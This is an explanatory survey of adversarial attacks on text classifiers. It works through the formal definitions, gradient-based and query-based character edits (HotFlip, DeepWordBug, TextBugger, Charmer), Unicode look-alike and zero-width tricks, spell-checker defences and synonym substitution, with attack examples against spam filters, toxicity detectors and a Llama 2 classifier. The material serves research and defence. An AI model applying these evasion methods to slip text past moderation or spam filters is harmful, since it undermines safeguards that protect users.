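# Adversarial attacks on text classifiers and the outliers they produce in embedding space

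## What an adversarial example is for a text classifier

A text classifier assigns a text one of a fixed set of labels, such as positive or negative for a film review, spam or legitimate for an email, or sport or business for a news item. An adversarial attack is a procedure that makes small changes to a text so that the classifier assigns a different label, although a human reader would still assign the original one. The altered text is called an adversarial example, and the classifier under attack is called the victim classifier. *TextAttack* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020), which introduced a software library of these attacks, gives an example using a sentiment classifier built on BERT, Google's pretrained language model. The classifier labels "Perfect performance by the actor" positive with a probability of 99%. Replacing "perfect" with "spotless" changes the label to negative,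 with a probability that rounds to 100%.

People were fooling text classifiers well before neural networks became the usual way to build them. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017) dates the field to 2004, when Dalvi and colleagues, and soon after them Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes could get a spam email past a linear filter while keeping it readable. Lowd and Meek's "good word" attack, described in *Non-Negative Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* (2018), appends words that are common in normal mail. The term "adversarial example" came later, from work on images. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) coined it for pictures with changes too small to see, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced a way to make them with little computation. *Adversarial Attacks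 on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (Zhang, Sheng and colleagues, 2019) credits the first attack on deep networks for text to Jia and Liang, who added distracting sentences to a document in 2017. However, *Generating Natural Language Adversarial Examples* (Alzantot, Sharma and colleagues, 2018) cites a 2016 attack by Papernot and colleagues that replaced words without regard for whether the result made sense. Alzantot and several other groups published attacks in 2017 and 2018, some of which tried to preserve the text's meaning.

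### From words to label probabilities

The classifier processes the five-word review in stages. The tokenizer splits the text into tokens, keeping common words whole and breaking rare ones into fragments, and adds a marker at the start. A lookup table then turns each token into its input embedding, a list of numbers (768 in the standard-size BERT) that depends on the token and its position but not yet on its neighbours. Each transformer layer (there are twelve in a BERT of that size) then recomputes every token's vector by mixing in information from the other tokens, so after a few layers the vector at "performance" contains some information about "perfect". Any vector that a layer computes for a token or a text is called a hidden representation.

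At the top of the stack one vector has to stand for the whole review, commonly the one at the start marker. This is the feature vector, $z$. Yoo, Jang and colleagues (2022), in *Detection of Word Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, write the classifier as a feature extractor, which maps the text to $z$, followed by a linear classifier. The linear step computes one score per label, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities:

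$$s_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad p_k = \frac{e^{s_k}}{\sum_j e^{s_j}}$$

Here $w_k$ and $b_k$ are numbers that training has fixed for label $k$. With only two labels the formula simplifies to

$$\ln\frac{p_{\text{pos}}}{p_{\text{neg}}} = (w_{\text{pos}} - w_{\text{neg}})\cdot z + (b_{\text{pos}} - b_{\text{neg}})$$

The decision boundary is the set of points where the right-hand side is zero and the classifier gives both labels equal probability. It is a flat surface in the space of feature vectors, and the log-odds on the left grow in proportion to the distance from it. All the complicated behaviour comes from the earlier layers, which compute the feature vectors.

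The classifier rates "Perfect performance by the actor" 99% positive, which is log-odds of about +4.6. It rates the "spotless" version at least 99.5% negative, which is log-odds of about −5.3 or lower, so replacing one word with a synonym moved the feature vector far past the decision boundary. An example from Alzantot and colleagues ended much closer to the boundary. Their victim, an older kind of recurrent network, labelled a review containing "terrible acting, terrible plot" negative at 78%. After five word changes, including "horrific" for "terrible" and "youngsters" for "kids", it labelled the review positive at 59.8%, a move from −1.3 to +0.4 in log-odds. The two classifiers differ, so the sizes do not compare exactly, but the second text stopped just past the boundary because the search ended at the first altered text with the wrong label. The attacker chooses only the words, and the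 classifier's layers determine where the feature vector $z$ lands. That position affects whether attacked texts look unusual inside the classifier.

### The formal definition

Yoo and colleagues define a successful adversarial example with two functions from texts to labels. $\mathcal{F}$ is the victim classifier, and $\mathcal{F}^*$ is an oracle that always returns the true label. An altered text $x_{\text{adv}}$ of an original $x$ succeeds if

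$$\mathcal{F}^*(x) = \mathcal{F}(x) \neq \mathcal{F}(x_{\text{adv}}), \qquad C_i(x, x_{\text{adv}}) = 1 \ \text{ for } i = 1, \dots, c$$

Each $C_i$ is a constraint, a test that compares the two texts and returns 1 for a pass. For the altered text to be an adversarial example, the classifier must label the original correctly and the altered text differently, and the altered text must pass every test.

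The formula uses the oracle only once, for the original text. It doesn't require the altered text to keep its true label, $\mathcal{F}^*(x_{\text{adv}}) = \mathcal{F}^*(x)$, although this is essential to an adversarial example. Zhang and colleagues include the requirement in their description, where an ideal classifier would still give the altered input its original class. In practice, no oracle is available while an attack tests thousands of candidate texts, so the constraints serve as a substitute. If they are too loose, "Dreadful performance by the actor" counts as a success even though the classifier has classified the sentence correctly. Researchers disagree about how well the usual constraints preserve the true label.

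### Why text is harder to attack than images

Szegedy and colleagues posed the image problem as a search for the smallest change $r$ that produces a chosen wrong label $l$:

$$\text{minimise } \|r\|_2 \quad \text{subject to } f(x+r) = l, \quad x + r \in [0,1]^m$$

Over 64 examples the average distortion came to about 0.0065 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1. Goodfellow and colleagues skipped most of the optimisation. They took the gradient of the training loss $J$ with respect to the pixels and moved every pixel by the same tiny amount in whichever direction raises the loss:

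$$\eta = \epsilon \,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

In the best-known picture from "Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples", no pixel changes by more than $\epsilon = 0.007$, the size of the smallest bit in an 8-bit image. The paper uses a linear model to explain how such a small change can alter a classifier's output. If an image has $n$ pixels and the average weight has magnitude $m$, the change shifts the model's score by $\epsilon m n$, which grows with the number of pixels even when $\epsilon$ stays the same.

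None of this carries over directly. There is no word 0.7% of the way from "perfect" to "spotless". An attacker can take a gradient step on a word's embedding, but, as Zhang and colleagues note, the resulting vector need not belong to any word. Rounding to nearby words does not rescue the idea, because, as Alzantot and colleagues point out, a sentence with every word replaced by a neighbour reads oddly. The text attacker therefore makes a few large changes where the image attacker makes a great many tiny ones. And every one of them is in principle visible, a point on which Alzantot and colleagues agree with Ahmed, Shareen and colleagues (2025), in *destroR*, a study of Bangla sentiment classifiers. (The exception is a letter replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet, which some fonts render identically.)

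Because text can't be changed in small steps, the attacker has to search among separate texts. Suppose each word has eight possible substitutes, the number of neighbours that Alzantot and colleagues fetch per word. Counting the original word, there are nine options per position, so the five-word review has $9^5 = 59{,}049$ versions and a review of 160 words has more than $10^{152}$. Text also needs different tests of whether the content has changed. Limiting the size of the perturbation works reasonably well for images, but changing "perfect" to "imperfect" adds only two letters and reverses the meaning.

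### The four parts of an attack

Morris and colleagues describe every attack by its goal, allowed edits, constraints and search method. In the "spotless" case, the goal was any wrong label, and the allowed edit was replacing a word with a near-synonym. Under the constraints, the new word had to be the same part of speech as the old one and a small distance from it, and the whole sentence had to stay close to the original as measured by a sentence encoder (a network that turns sentences into vectors for comparison). The search tried replacing the most influential words first.

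An attack is untargeted if the attacker accepts any wrong label and targeted if the attacker wants a particular one. In *Token-Modification Adversarial Attacks for Natural Language Processing*, Roth, Gao and colleagues (2021) describe these goals in terms of the classifier's loss. The untargeted attacker raises the loss for the true label, and the targeted attacker lowers it for the desired label. When there are only two labels, the two goals are the same.

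Edits can replace, insert, delete or reorder words or characters, and replacement is by far the most common. Constraints rule out most of the candidates. Some are meant to preserve meaning, and others to avoid making a reader suspicious. Roth and colleagues illustrate the difference with a sentence to be translated, "Save me it's over 100°F". Changing the number to 102 arouses no suspicion but alters the meaning. Constraints can also limit the amount of editing. Ahmed and colleagues require a similarity of at least 0.7 from a multilingual sentence encoder and let their word-swapping attack change no more than 20% of the tokens. *Searching for a Search Method* (2020) uses "attack search space" for the altered texts that the allowed edits can produce and that satisfy the constraints.

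The search method determines which of these texts the attacker tries and in what order. According to Roth and colleagues, the search ends when the attacker reaches the goal or has no texts left to try that meet the constraints. Attackers also set a budget of queries, which are calls to the victim classifier. *Towards Improving Adversarial Training of NLP Models* (2021) allows 200 queries per text when generating training material and 2,000 when evaluating a classifier. An attack that runs out of queries counts as a failure, even if a longer search would have succeeded.

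Describing attacks this way shows how much they share. Morris and colleagues broke down sixteen published attacks and found mostly the same components, with one or two new ones in each. People still build attacks mostly from existing components. *Vulnerability of Natural Language Classifiers to Evolutionary Generated Adversarial Text* (2026) combines the guided word substitutions of an earlier attack with a genetic algorithm, a search that generates new candidates from the best ones so far, and reports larger drops in accuracy than competing attacks.

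### What the attacker can see

An attacker with full access to the model can compute gradients, and one backward pass gives a rough estimate of how much each possible edit would raise the loss. Roth and colleagues point out that this estimate assumes the loss is nearly linear around the text and that separate edits have independent effects. Both assumptions are probably false most of the time, but the search for an adversarial example usually succeeds anyway.

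An attacker who sees only the label probabilities has to query the classifier repeatedly. The attacker usually deletes or masks a word, queries the classifier again and notes how far the probability of the true label falls. If the classifier returns only the label, the attacker can't measure these changes, because the output stays the same until the label flips.

Papers name these levels inconsistently. Fazla, Krauter and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness of Misinformation Classification Systems to Adversarial Examples Through BeamAttack*, call access to gradients white-box, access to probabilities grey-box and access to predictions alone black-box. Alzantot and colleagues call their own attack black-box although it uses probabilities, and Biggio and Roli use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the type of model but not its trained parameters. It is therefore safer to say what the attacker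 sees. Biggio and Roli also caution that even a "zero-knowledge" attacker knows what task the classifier performs, and so has a fair idea of what data it was trained on and which edits might matter.

### The datasets

Four English datasets turn up in study after study. The lengths below are the medians that Yoo and colleagues give for their benchmark.

| Dataset | Texts | Labels | Median length |
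|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB | film reviews | positive, negative | 161 |
| Yelp | restaurant reviews | positive, negative | 152 |
| AG-News | short news items | four topics | 44 |
| SST-2 | single sentences from film reviews | positive, negative | 16 |

A long text gives the attacker more places to edit. Alzantot and colleagues fooled their sentiment classifier on 97% of IMDB reviews, but fooled a second classifier, which judges whether one sentence follows from another, on only 70% of texts. They attribute the lower rate to the length of the sentences they could edit, which averaged nine words. Length can't be the only factor, though, because in the benchmark of Yoo and colleagues, TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack behind the "spotless" example, fooled BERT on 96% of SST-2 sentences but 81% of the longer AG-News items. Longer texts do reliably take more queries to attack, with an average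 of 91 per text on SST-2 and 558 on IMDB.

### How researchers score attacks and detectors

The attack success rate is the share of originally correct predictions that the attacker manages to flip. Accuracy under attack is the share of all test texts that the classifier still labels correctly once the attacker has had a try at each. The two are linked:

$$\text{accuracy under attack} = \text{original accuracy} \times (1 - \text{success rate})$$

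In the same benchmark, BERT's accuracy on AG-News before the attack is 94.2%. A success rate of 81% leaves an accuracy under attack of $0.942 \times 0.19$, or about 18%, the figure Yoo and colleagues report. Accuracy under attack also counts the classifier's ordinary mistakes, which the success rate excludes.

An attack's success rate means little unless you know the constraints the attack had to meet. TextFooler succeeded against BERT on 99% of IMDB reviews, while a variant with stricter similarity requirements succeeded on 11%.

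A detector has a different task, which is to give each incoming text a suspicion score and flag the texts above some threshold. The true positive rate is the share of attacked texts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of ordinary texts that it wrongly flags. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are attacked. Yoo and colleagues define "true positive rate" as if it were precision, but their results show that this is a slip of wording. They fix the false positive rate at 10% and use roughly equal numbers of attacked and ordinary texts, so even a detector that caught every attack would have a precision of only about $1/1.1$, or 91%. They report values up to 99.8%, which are too high to be precision. Their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and true positive rate) are also consistent with the standard definition.

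A detector's precision, the share of its alarms that are correct, depends on how common attacks are, so it can be much lower in real use than in a test. For TextFooler attacks on BERT with IMDB reviews, the best method of Yoo and colleagues has a true positive rate of 96.6% at a false positive rate of 10%. At those rates, 91% of alarms are correct when half the texts are attacks, but only about 1% are when one text in a thousand is an attack.

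In their main experiments, Yoo and colleagues included only successful attacks in the attacked group, so they did not test the detector on altered texts whose predicted label stayed the same.

AUC, the area under the curve of true positive rate against false positive rate, doesn't require choosing a threshold. It equals the probability that the detector ranks a random attacked text as more suspicious than a random ordinary one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But AUC averages over thresholds that nobody would use, so it can rank two detectors in the opposite order from their performance at a practical threshold. For one synonym attack on BERT and IMDB, Yoo and colleagues compared a detector that looks for rare words with one that estimates how common a text's feature vector is. The rare-word detector had the lower AUC, 0.908 against 0.924, but at a false positive rate of 10% it caught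 88% of the attacks, compared with 76% for the other.

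## Attacks that change characters

Readers take "beuatiful" for "beautiful", but the classifier's tokenizer matches letters against a fixed vocabulary that doesn't include the misspelling. Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, give the example of a review that praises a film as "relentless and beautiful in its downbeat darkness". Swapping two letters to make "beuatiful" changed the predicted label from positive to negative, as did dropping the "o" from "downbeat".

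### How one typo changes the input

A subword tokenizer such as BERT's deals with an unfamiliar word by cutting the longest piece it has in its vocabulary off the front, then doing the same with what remains. Suppose, for illustration, that the vocabulary contains "beautiful" as a whole word but only short pieces of the misspelling:

| Word | Tokens |
|---|---|
| beautiful | beautiful |
| beuatiful | be + ua + ti + ful |

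Before the edit, the classifier received one input vector for "beautiful", which it had learned to associate with praise. After the edit, it receives four vectors for fragments that occur in many different words, and every later token shifts three positions. The transformer layers could in principle combine the fragments into a representation close to that of "beautiful", but few training texts contain that sequence, so the layers have had little training in doing so.

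Older classifiers that take whole words as input lose even the fragments of an altered word. In *Black-box Generation of Adversarial Text Sequences to Evade Deep Learning Classifiers*, Gao, Lanchantin and colleagues (2018) show a spam email before and after tokenization for their word-level classifier. The email offers to "ref inance" a loan. Tokenization kept "ref" but replaced "inance" with a marker for an unknown word. When they also changed "news" to "nwes" and "thousands" to "thuosands", the classifier's spam score fell from 1.00 to 0.14.

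In the email collection that Gao and colleagues used, 70% of the unknown-word marker's occurrences were in spam. Misspelling words therefore worked better for making legitimate mail look like spam than for making spam look legitimate, which is what a spammer wants. This also means that attacked texts may not always be outliers. A legitimate email full of misspellings is oddly written, but to a word-level classifier it may look much like the ordinary spam in its training data.

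Some classifiers build each word's vector from its characters, so they need no marker for unknown words. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) compared words' nearest neighbours in such a classifier before and after an edit. Changing "local" to "loral" put the word closest to "moral" and "coral", and changing "past" to "pas!t" put it near "pasture" and "pastor". In both examples, the original word was no longer among the five nearest neighbours.

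One might expect classifiers that use characters or subwords to cope better with typos, since part of the word survives. Pruthi and colleagues found the opposite. They attacked sentiment classifiers with four kinds of edit: swapping two adjacent letters, dropping a letter, adding one, or replacing one with its neighbour on the keyboard. The attacker could not touch a word's first or last letter, words of fewer than four letters, or very common words such as "the". For one-edit attacks they tried every permitted edit until the label flipped. For two-edit attacks they kept the edit that had lowered the classifier's confidence most and searched again. The accuracies, in per cent, were:

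| Input to the classifier | No attack | One edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole words | 79.2 | 58.6 | 40.2 |
| Words and characters | 80.5 | 56.6 | 35.6 |
| Characters | 70.3 | 32.6 | 14.0 |
| Subwords (BERT) | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |

They attribute this to finer tokens giving the attacker more distinct inputs to choose from. A whole-word classifier treats nearly all misspellings of "beautiful" as the same unknown word, so if one fails, the others usually fail too. For a subword or character classifier, each misspelling is a new input that might get a wrong label. The number of possible misspellings also depends on the type of edit. "Beautiful" allows six swaps of neighbouring inner letters but about 200 insertions, and BERT's accuracy fell to 64.1% under swaps and 46.2% under insertions. BERT differs from the other three classifiers in much more than its tokenizer, so the cleanest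 comparison is among those three, which share an architecture. There too, the character-only version lost the most accuracy.

The edits rarely misled people. Readers identified the original sentiment of 48 of 50 successfully attacked reviews and 49 of 50 unaltered ones.

### HotFlip: choosing the edit from the gradient

Trying every edit takes many queries. An attacker who can compute gradients can estimate the effects of all the edits at once, as Ebrahimi and colleagues did with HotFlip.

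Their classifier takes each character as a one-hot vector, a list with one entry per character of the alphabet, in which the entry for the character present is 1 and the rest are 0. Write $x_{ij}$ for the vector of the $j$-th character in the $i$-th word. Replacing character $a$ with character $b$ at that position means adding a vector $v$ that has $-1$ in the entry for $a$, $+1$ in the entry for $b$, and zeros everywhere else in the text. For a small step, the loss $J$ changes by approximately the gradient times the step:

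$$J(x+v,\,y) \approx J(x,y) + \nabla_x J(x,y)\cdot v$$

Since $v$ has only two non-zero entries, only two terms of the product survive:

$$J(x+v,\,y) - J(x,y) \approx \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(b)}} - \frac{\partial J}{\partial x_{ij}^{(a)}}$$

The attacker computes this difference for every position and every replacement character and picks the largest.

The loss has a derivative even with respect to a character that isn't in the text, because the classifier multiplies the one-hot vector by a table of character embeddings. If $E_c$ is the embedding of character $c$ and $g$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the embedding at this position, the derivative for $c$ is $E_c \cdot g$, and the estimate becomes $(E_b - E_a)\cdot g$. HotFlip therefore searches for the character whose embedding lies furthest from the current one in the direction that raises the loss. One forward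 and one backward pass give $g$ at every position, and the estimates can then be computed by multiplication.

Replacing a character is a large enough step that the estimate can rank the edits wrongly, so the attacker needs a forward pass on the altered text to check which label the classifier assigns.

HotFlip treats insertions and deletions as series of flips. Inserting a letter pushes the rest of the word one place to the right, so HotFlip adds up the estimates for a flip at the insertion point and at each later position in the word. Edits with more flips would then tend to get bigger totals because they have more terms. To compensate, Ebrahimi and colleagues divide the total by the length of the step, $\sqrt{2N}$ for $N$ flips, since each flip contributes one $-1$ and one $+1$.

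One edit is often not enough, and the best pair of edits need not include the best single edit. HotFlip therefore uses a beam search, which keeps the $b$ most promising altered texts at each step instead of only the best one. It computes new gradients for each text it has kept, so the score of a sequence of edits $c_1, \dots, c_r$ adds up estimates made on successive versions of the text:

$$\sum_{k=1}^{r} \frac{\partial J(x_{k-1})}{\partial c_k}$$

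$x_0$ is the original text and $x_k$ is the text after the first $k$ edits. Recomputing the gradients lets the search account for how earlier edits change the effect of later ones. With a beam of width $b$ and $r$ steps, the search needs on the order of $br$ forward passes and as many backward passes. Measuring the exact loss of every candidate would take about $brL|V|$ forward passes for a text of $L$ characters and an alphabet of $|V|$ characters. For a text of 200 characters, an alphabet of 70, a beam of 10 and five steps, the exact method takes about 700,000 forward passes, while the gradient method takes about 50 forward and 50 backward passes.

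Ebrahimi and colleagues tested the method on AG-News with a character-based classifier. They allowed edits to at most 10% of the characters, and no edit could produce another word in the vocabulary. On average, changing 4.2% of the characters was enough to give the wrong label a probability of 0.5. When they required a probability of 0.9, the beam search still succeeded on more than 90% of the texts, so an attacker who keeps editing characters can push a text well past the decision boundary. In one case, changing a single character, "mood" to "mooP", switched the prediction from World at 57% to Science/Technology at 95%. Human accuracy fell only from 87.5% on the original texts to 85.7% on the altered ones.

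The same formula can rank replacements for whole words, but preserving the meaning is much harder. When Ebrahimi and colleagues strictly limited which words could replace which, changing one or two words flipped the classifier's label for only 41 film-review sentences, or 2% of those it had labelled correctly.

### Scoring words without gradients

Most attackers of a commercial service can't compute its gradients. DeepWordBug, the attack that Gao and colleagues introduced, needs only the classifier's output probabilities. It first finds the words that matter most, then misspells them. They tried four ways to score a word $x_i$, where $F$ is the classifier's score for its prediction:

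$$\text{Replace-1} = F(x_1,\dots,x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_1,\dots,\text{unknown},\dots,x_n)$$
$$\text{Head} = F(x_1,\dots,x_i) - F(x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})$$
$$\text{Tail} = F(x_i,\dots,x_n) - F(x_{i+1},\dots,x_n)$$
$$\text{Combined} = \text{Head} + \lambda\,\text{Tail}$$

For the word "favorite" in "This is definitely my favorite restaurant", the head score compares the classifier's output for "This is definitely my favorite" with its output for "This is definitely my". The tail score compares "favorite restaurant" with "restaurant". The combined score uses the context on both sides by adding the tail score, weighted by $\lambda$, to the head score. DeepWordBug then edits the highest-scoring words in turn, either swapping two letters or replacing, deleting or inserting one at random. The choice of edit hardly matters against a word-level classifier, because nearly all misspellings are mapped to the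 same unknown-word token.

Across eight datasets, misspelling the words chosen by the tail score reduced a word-level recurrent network's accuracy by an average of 68% of its original value, while misspelling random words reduced it by 7%. For a character-level network, the best score was Replace-1, with an average reduction of 49%. The edits were easy to notice. The attack could make up to 30 edits per text, which for the word-level network meant up to 30 misspelt words, and the average AG-News item has only 41 words. In one email shown in the paper, the attack changed "gas system to the carthage" to "gsa ststem tp hte caethage".

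Gao and colleagues' original version of DeepWordBug also makes every edit it is allowed, without checking whether the label has already flipped. On the spam dataset, the classifier gave the wrong label a probability above 0.9 for 90% of the altered texts that fooled it, which puts those texts well past the decision boundary.

TextBugger, from Li, Ji and colleagues (2018), in *TextBugger*, makes fewer edits and chooses them more carefully. It splits the document into sentences, queries the classifier on each one alone, and starts with the sentence that most strongly supports the current label. Within that sentence it ranks the words by deleting each in turn. For each important word it then generates five alternatives:

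- a space inside the word ("f oolish")
- a deleted letter ("folish")
- two swapped letters ("fooilsh")
- a look-alike or neighbouring character ("fo0lish")
- a different word with a similar embedding ("silly")

TextBugger keeps whichever alternative lowers the probability most, and repeats until the label flips or the text's similarity to the original falls below 0.8. The fifth option makes it partly a word-level attack, which affects how well it works against a spell-checker.

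Li and colleagues tested it on commercial sentiment services using IMDB reviews. The table gives success rates in per cent, and the last column gives the rates after a Microsoft spell-checker corrected the attacked texts.

| Service | DeepWordBug | TextBugger | TextBugger, spell-checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google Cloud NLP | 43.6 | 70.1 | 22.2 |
| IBM Watson | 34.5 | 97.1 | 27.1 |
| Microsoft Azure | 56.3 | 100 | 32.2 |
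| Amazon AWS | 68.1 | 100 | 20.8 |

TextBugger changed between 1% and 9% of the words, and DeepWordBug changed 10%. TextBugger succeeded on 60% of texts against Perspective, Google's service for detecting toxic comments. These figures are historical, since Li and colleagues reported the weaknesses to the companies whose services they attacked, and the companies promised to fix them in their next versions. In a study with 297 crowd workers, people gave 94.9% of the attacked texts their original label, compared with 95.5% of unaltered texts, and noticed only about 30% of the edits.

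### Look-alike and invisible characters

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character a computer can display, allows edits that a reader can't notice. The Cyrillic "а" looks the same as the Latin "a" in many fonts but has a different number. *Fall of Giants* (2021) describes an attack with zero-width characters, which take up no space when displayed, so an attacker can put any number of them inside a word. In 2018, the security company Avanan had already discovered phishing emails that used zero-width characters to hide malicious links from Microsoft's filters.

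Boucher and colleagues extended the idea to control characters, which change how a program displays text. Some make text run from right to left, so the letters are stored in a different order from the one on screen. Others hide a neighbouring character on screen but leave it in the file. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022), which applies these edits to automated fact-checking, explains that they mainly disrupt tokenization. The classifier's vocabulary lacks the strange characters, so the tokenizer returns unknown-word markers or the wrong subwords. The attacker needs only the classifier's outputs to search for good positions. In the fact-checking experiments, the search often led to names and main verbs, the words a claim depends on most.

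### Charmer: fewer edits, newer models

DeepWordBug and TextBugger save queries by choosing a word first and then considering only a few misspellings of it. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (Abad Rocamora, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced Charmer, which ranks individual character positions instead of choosing a word first. Charmer measures the size of an attack by the Levenshtein distance, the smallest number of insertions, deletions and replacements that turn one text into the other.

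Charmer inserts, deletes and replaces characters with one operation. It puts an invisible placeholder before, between and after the characters of a text, so "Hello" has eleven slots. Writing a letter over a placeholder inserts the letter, writing a placeholder over a letter deletes it, and writing one letter over another replaces it. Charmer tests each slot by putting a space there and measuring the loss, which is the highest score of any wrong label minus the score of the true one. It keeps the 20 slots with the highest loss, tries every character of the alphabet in each, and makes the best edit. It then ranks the slots again and repeats the process, stopping as soon as the label changes.

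On AG-News with BERT, Charmer succeeded on 98.5% of texts with an average of 3.7 edits. In the same test, DeepWordBug succeeded on 60.5% with 11.8 edits, and TextBugger on 50.9%. On the single sentences of SST-2, Charmer succeeded against BERT every time, with an average of 1.5 edits. However, it needs many queries. An SST-2 sentence has about 214 slots, so with an alphabet of 60 characters each edit would take about 1,400 calls to the classifier. That is practical on one's own machine, but a commercial service could easily notice it.

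Abad Rocamora and colleagues also attacked Llama 2-Chat 7B, a language model from Meta. They used it as a classifier by giving it a text with instructions to classify it and comparing the probabilities of the possible answers. A faster version of Charmer succeeded on 95% of SST-2 sentences with an average of 2.6 edits. It also succeeded on 94% and 97% of the examples in two datasets of sentence pairs. Even a model with billions of parameters was therefore vulnerable to a few typos. But Llama 2 came out in 2023 and is small by current standards, so we can't infer much from this result about how the leading models of 2026 would do.

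### Does a spell-checker solve the problem?

Correcting the text before classification should undo attacks that rely on misspellings. According to Abad Rocamora and colleagues, character-level attacks lost relevance because such defences seemed so strong. Many researchers now concentrate on word-level attacks, which leave no misspellings to correct. *RTD-Guard* (Zhu, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls word-level attacks the most prevalent threat to language systems in production because they best combine effectiveness with stealth. The paper tests its detector on four of them.

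Early experiments partly support the objection. Gao and colleagues ran attacked AG-News items through a standard autocorrect program. An attack that inserted one letter in each chosen word cut accuracy from 88% to 12%, and correction brought it back to 82%. After an attack that deleted two letters per word, correction restored accuracy only to 34%, not far above the 25% expected from guessing among four topics. The Microsoft spell-checker removed more than two-thirds of TextBugger's successes on all four services in the table above. Some of the remaining successes relied on word substitutions, fewer than 10% of which the checker reversed. In both experiments, the attacker chose the edits without the corrector in place, so the results overstate how well correction would work against an attacker who could query the whole system.

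Pruthi and colleagues ran a harder test, in which the attacker searched for edits that fooled the corrector and classifier together. Their corrector is a recurrent network that represents each word by its first letter, its last letter and an unordered count of the letters in between, and predicts the intended word from the whole sentence. "Beuatiful" and "beautiful" have identical representations, so swapping inner letters has no effect. When the network doesn't recognise a word, a second network trained on more text can predict it, or the system can substitute a neutral word such as "a".

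With the neutral-word option, BERT's accuracy under a one-edit attack rose from 45.8% to 75.0%, compared with 67.0% for an off-the-shelf spell-checker and 47.0% for adding attacked texts to the training data. Accuracy with the second network was lower, at 73.0%, even though its word error rate was 6.9% against 10.6% for the neutral word. Pruthi and colleagues attribute this to sensitivity, which they measure by giving the corrector many misspellings of a word and counting how many different outputs the classifier can distinguish, as a share of the misspellings tried. A corrector that makes the same mistake every time leaves an attacker fewer ways to change the classifier's input than one that is usually right but varies. Sensitivity was 14.7% with the second network and 11.3% with the neutral word.

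All these results assume an attacker who keeps to the rules about which letters to edit. Abad Rocamora and colleagues put Charmer up against this corrector and against robust encoding, a 2020 defence by Jones and colleagues that groups words a typo could confuse and gives the classifier only the group. They then lifted the attacker's restrictions one at a time. The success rates on SST-2, in per cent, were:

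| Restriction lifted | Word-recognition corrector | Robust encoding |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.3 | 1.0 |
| At most one edit per word | 74.1 | 5.5 |
| No edits to words under four letters | 74.6 | 1.0 |
| Last letter fixed | 93.9 | 71.7 |
| First letter fixed | 98.6 | 88.9 |
| Lower-case English letters only | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| All | 100 | 100 |

Even with every restriction applied, Charmer succeeded against the corrector on 70% of texts, partly because it could make up to ten edits, while Pruthi and colleagues had allowed two. Robust encoding stopped almost every attack under the full restrictions but almost none without them.

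Restrictions on edits can help preserve meaning. Removing the first letter of "ships" leaves "hips", and an attack that is free to turn words into other words may change what the text means. Abad Rocamora and colleagues accept that an edit may sacrifice a single word as long as the sentence keeps its overall meaning, which they judge by a sentence encoder's similarity score. Preserving meaning doesn't justify the last restriction in the list, which bars the use of capitals, digits, punctuation and spaces, because anyone can read "beau!iful". Lifting that restriction alone raised the success rate against robust encoding from 1% to 98%, even though the first and last letters and short words were still protected and only one edit per word was allowed.

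A corrector designed for a wider range of edits would probably do better. In the TextBugger experiments on IMDB reviews, Microsoft's checker repaired inserted spaces more easily than any other edit. Unicode edits need a different remedy, because a corrector trained on ordinary typos has no entry for a Cyrillic letter or a zero-width space. The corrector of Pruthi and colleagues recognises only 66 characters. Software can replace look-alikes and strip invisible characters before tokenization with little computation, but it can't remove every zero-width character, because some scripts and many emoji depend on them. Correction also lowers accuracy when nobody is attacking. On unaltered SST-2 sentences, BERT's accuracy fell from 92.4% to 88.5% with the word-recognition corrector and to 83.9% with robust encoding.

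The alternative is to train the classifier on attacked texts, which barely helped in Pruthi and colleagues' experiments. It worked better when Charmer generated the examples throughout training. The success rate of one-edit attacks on BERT fell from 64% to 20%, but accuracy on unaltered sentences also fell, from 92.4% to 87.2%. The training did not protect against TextFooler, the synonym-swapping attack, which succeeded on 95% of sentences both before and after.

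## Attacks that swap in synonyms

A word-level attack leaves no misspellings to correct. At each step, the attacker chooses a word to change and a replacement for it. The choice of word affects how many changes and queries the attack needs, and the replacement affects whether the text keeps its meaning. Three attacks from 2018 and 2019 (a genetic algorithm, PWWS and TextFooler) made these choices differently, and later attacks reuse many of their parts.

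### Finding words with the same meaning

An attacker can look up synonyms in WordNet, a large database that groups English words by sense, or find them with word vectors. A word vector is a list of numbers that represents a word, based on the words that tend to appear around it. Words from similar contexts get similar vectors, so a word's nearest neighbours are often its synonyms, but they are often its opposites too, because people use "cheap" and "expensive" in the same kinds of sentence. *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints* (Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha et al., 2016) lists the five nearest neighbours of "expensive" in GloVe, a popular set of word vectors: "pricey", "cheaper", "costly", "overpriced" and "inexpensive". Replacing "expensive" with "inexpensive" would reverse the meaning.

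Counter-fitting adjusts existing vectors using lists of known antonyms $A$ and synonyms $S$. It measures the distance between two vectors as $d = 1 - \cos$, which is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. Writing $v$ for the old vectors and $v'$ for the new ones, it minimises the sum of three costs:

$$\text{antonyms: } \sum_{(u,w)\in A} \max\big(0,\; 1 - d(v'_u, v'_w)\big)$$
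$$\text{synonyms: } \sum_{(u,w)\in S} d(v'_u, v'_w)$$
$$\text{preservation: } \sum_{i}\sum_{j \in N(i)} \max\big(0,\; d(v'_i, v'_j) - d(v_i, v_j)\big)$$

An antonym pair at a distance of 0.3 adds 0.7 to the first term, and adds nothing once the two vectors are at right angles. The second term falls as synonyms move closer together. The third penalises moving a word away from its neighbours $N(i)$, the words originally within a distance of 0.2 of it. Without this term, the procedure could fit the synonym and antonym lists but destroy the other information in the vectors.

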